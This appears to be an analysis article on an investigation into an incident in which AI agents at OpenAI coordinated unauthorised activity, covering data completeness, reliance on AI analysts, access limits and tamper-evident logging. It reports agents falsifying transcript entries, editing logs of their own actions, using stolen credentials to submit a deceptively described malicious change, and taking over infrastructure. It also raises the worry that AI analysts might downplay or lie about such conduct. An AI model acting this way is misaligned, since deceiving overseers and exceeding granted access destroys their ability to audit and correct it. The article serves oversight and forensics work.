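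The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for places where the actual time appeared in a transcript, for instance in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Errors were probably larger in stretches with few known times, which were rare in the test.

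The investigators found it harder to tell whether they had the right transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took 15 messages about the attack from a random sample of the board and could identify who had written only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

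For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board, whether or not they looked suspicious. The investigators learned only then that agents had successfully falsified some of the entries. Cotra told The Indian Express that they learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, its account of the attack would have been much less complete.

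The investigators then tested the larger set by drawing 100 random messages from the board and having an AI system search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and only the responsible agent for another six, leaving one unexplained. Most of the six came from periods missing from the transcripts, because a transcript had ended early or a restart of the agent's computer had wiped part of it.

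From this, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 95% to almost 100% for the agents' share of the activity, and from 86% to 97% for the share captured in the transcripts.

This is a good test because OpenAI held the board and the transcripts as separate records of the same events, so each could expose gaps in the other. But it doesn't cover messages that never reached this board, and the agents also communicated elsewhere in Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of their unauthorised communication within Artifactory, and the investigators' searches suggested that the outside services carried only a small share of the total.

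### Falsified entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. Every case the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed some falsified entries that the investigators found by other means.

Many more agents were interested in tampering than managed it. At least 20% of agents clearly considered it, and about 50% did under a looser definition. Some also edited accessible logs of their past actions. These edits did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those separately.

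Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they could not rule it out. They doubt it happened mainly because there is a large gap between an obvious test and a change that leaves no sign. If agents had crossed that gap, they would expect to have seen some attempts of intermediate quality. This argument is fairly persuasive for hundreds of agents working on the same problem with varying success, but it would be weaker for a single agent, which might leave no such range of attempts.

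A bigger concern is that agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, and by 19 July agents had gained much deeper access to OpenAI's systems. The investigators thought tampering unlikely because they never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

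Falsified entries can do more damage than missing ones because, unlike a visible gap, a convincing false entry gives an investigator no reason to look for other evidence.

### Relying on AI analysts

The investigators could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. If the average was 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 130,000 hours to read them all, or 65 years of full-time work. The team instead used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free.

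The AI analysts produced more than a thousand pages, and the team could check only part of them. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that the analysts' work was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

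Some errors favoured the agents under investigation. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst that wrote this up did not make the deception clear. A second AI analyst, which the team had asked to review the case, suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved the change.

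The analysts were mostly copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the analysts lying, but were not confident that they would have caught it. A model from another developer would have reduced this risk, though it could still share some of the same habits.

These weaknesses leave the investigation with stronger evidence for what agents did than for what they did not do. If an analyst reports that an agent stole a password, a person can read that part of the transcript and check. A report that no agent alerted a human is much harder to check, because the evidence is everything the analyst read and did not flag.

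The investigators believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But the work would have taken that person 65 years, and without AI the investigators would have understood far less of the attack.

### The dispute over access

On 28 July, METR published its proposal for investigating such incidents, and it agreed terms with OpenAI a day later. The agreement covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It left out three topics that METR had proposed: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the security of OpenAI's systems and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

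The investigators could not run the main model behind the attack, and OpenAI had closed that model to its own researchers too. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could read the agents' logs only at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It limited the report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private version had more than 100.

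Critics argued that these limits left out too much. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure probably mattered more. His criticism carries more weight because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the investigators. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the argument that trade secrets justify such limits, noting that outside experts already get access to nuclear systems and aircraft.

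Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, made similar objections in November, when OpenAI announced that METR and three other groups would assess its models. OpenAI can choose which staff one of the groups, Apollo Research, may speak to, and can withhold information from it for security or intellectual property reasons. The magazine contrasted this with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

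METR says outside investigations currently depend on companies agreeing to them. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They add that OpenAI answered their questions openly and invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They took no payment, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

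Readers can be reasonably confident in what the investigation found about 7 to 13 July, because the investigators tested how complete their data was and published the result. But the footnote supports part of the critics' case. An investigator who needs an invitation has a reason to be gentle, and outsiders cannot tell how much this affected the wording. The excluded days also matter because the agents had their best opportunity to alter evidence after 13 July.

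### Making records harder to lose or falsify

The simplest protection is to send a copy of each record somewhere the agent cannot reach, as OpenAI did with the transcripts. This has to happen quickly, because an agent may be able to change any record still on a machine it controls.

Append-only storage lets a system add entries but not change or delete them. One way to make changes detectable is to attach a digest to each entry, which is a short code calculated from the entry and the digest before it:

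Digest of entry *n* = *H*(entry *n*, digest of entry *n* − 1)

Here *H* is a function whose result changes unpredictably if even one character of its input changes. Changing an old entry therefore changes every later digest. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the digests, so another organisation should regularly store a copy of the latest one. An investigator can then compare that copy with the corresponding digest in the log.

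Append-only storage protects an entry only after the system has written it, so it would also preserve an entry that was false from the start, like the falsified ones in the Hugging Face transcripts. To catch false entries, investigators need a second record of the same action from a source the agent does not control, such as a network log made on another machine.

AISI reported in December 2026 that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable record of what they are doing, so records of their actions are also becoming more important.

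Records held by other organisations are usually the hardest to falsify. The agents' logs that Hugging Face recovered from another company's test environment are one example. If an agent has a 10% chance of falsifying each of three records of an event, and those chances are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of falsifying all three. But if one administrator account controls all three, an agent that takes over that account can change them together, and the extra records add almost no protection.
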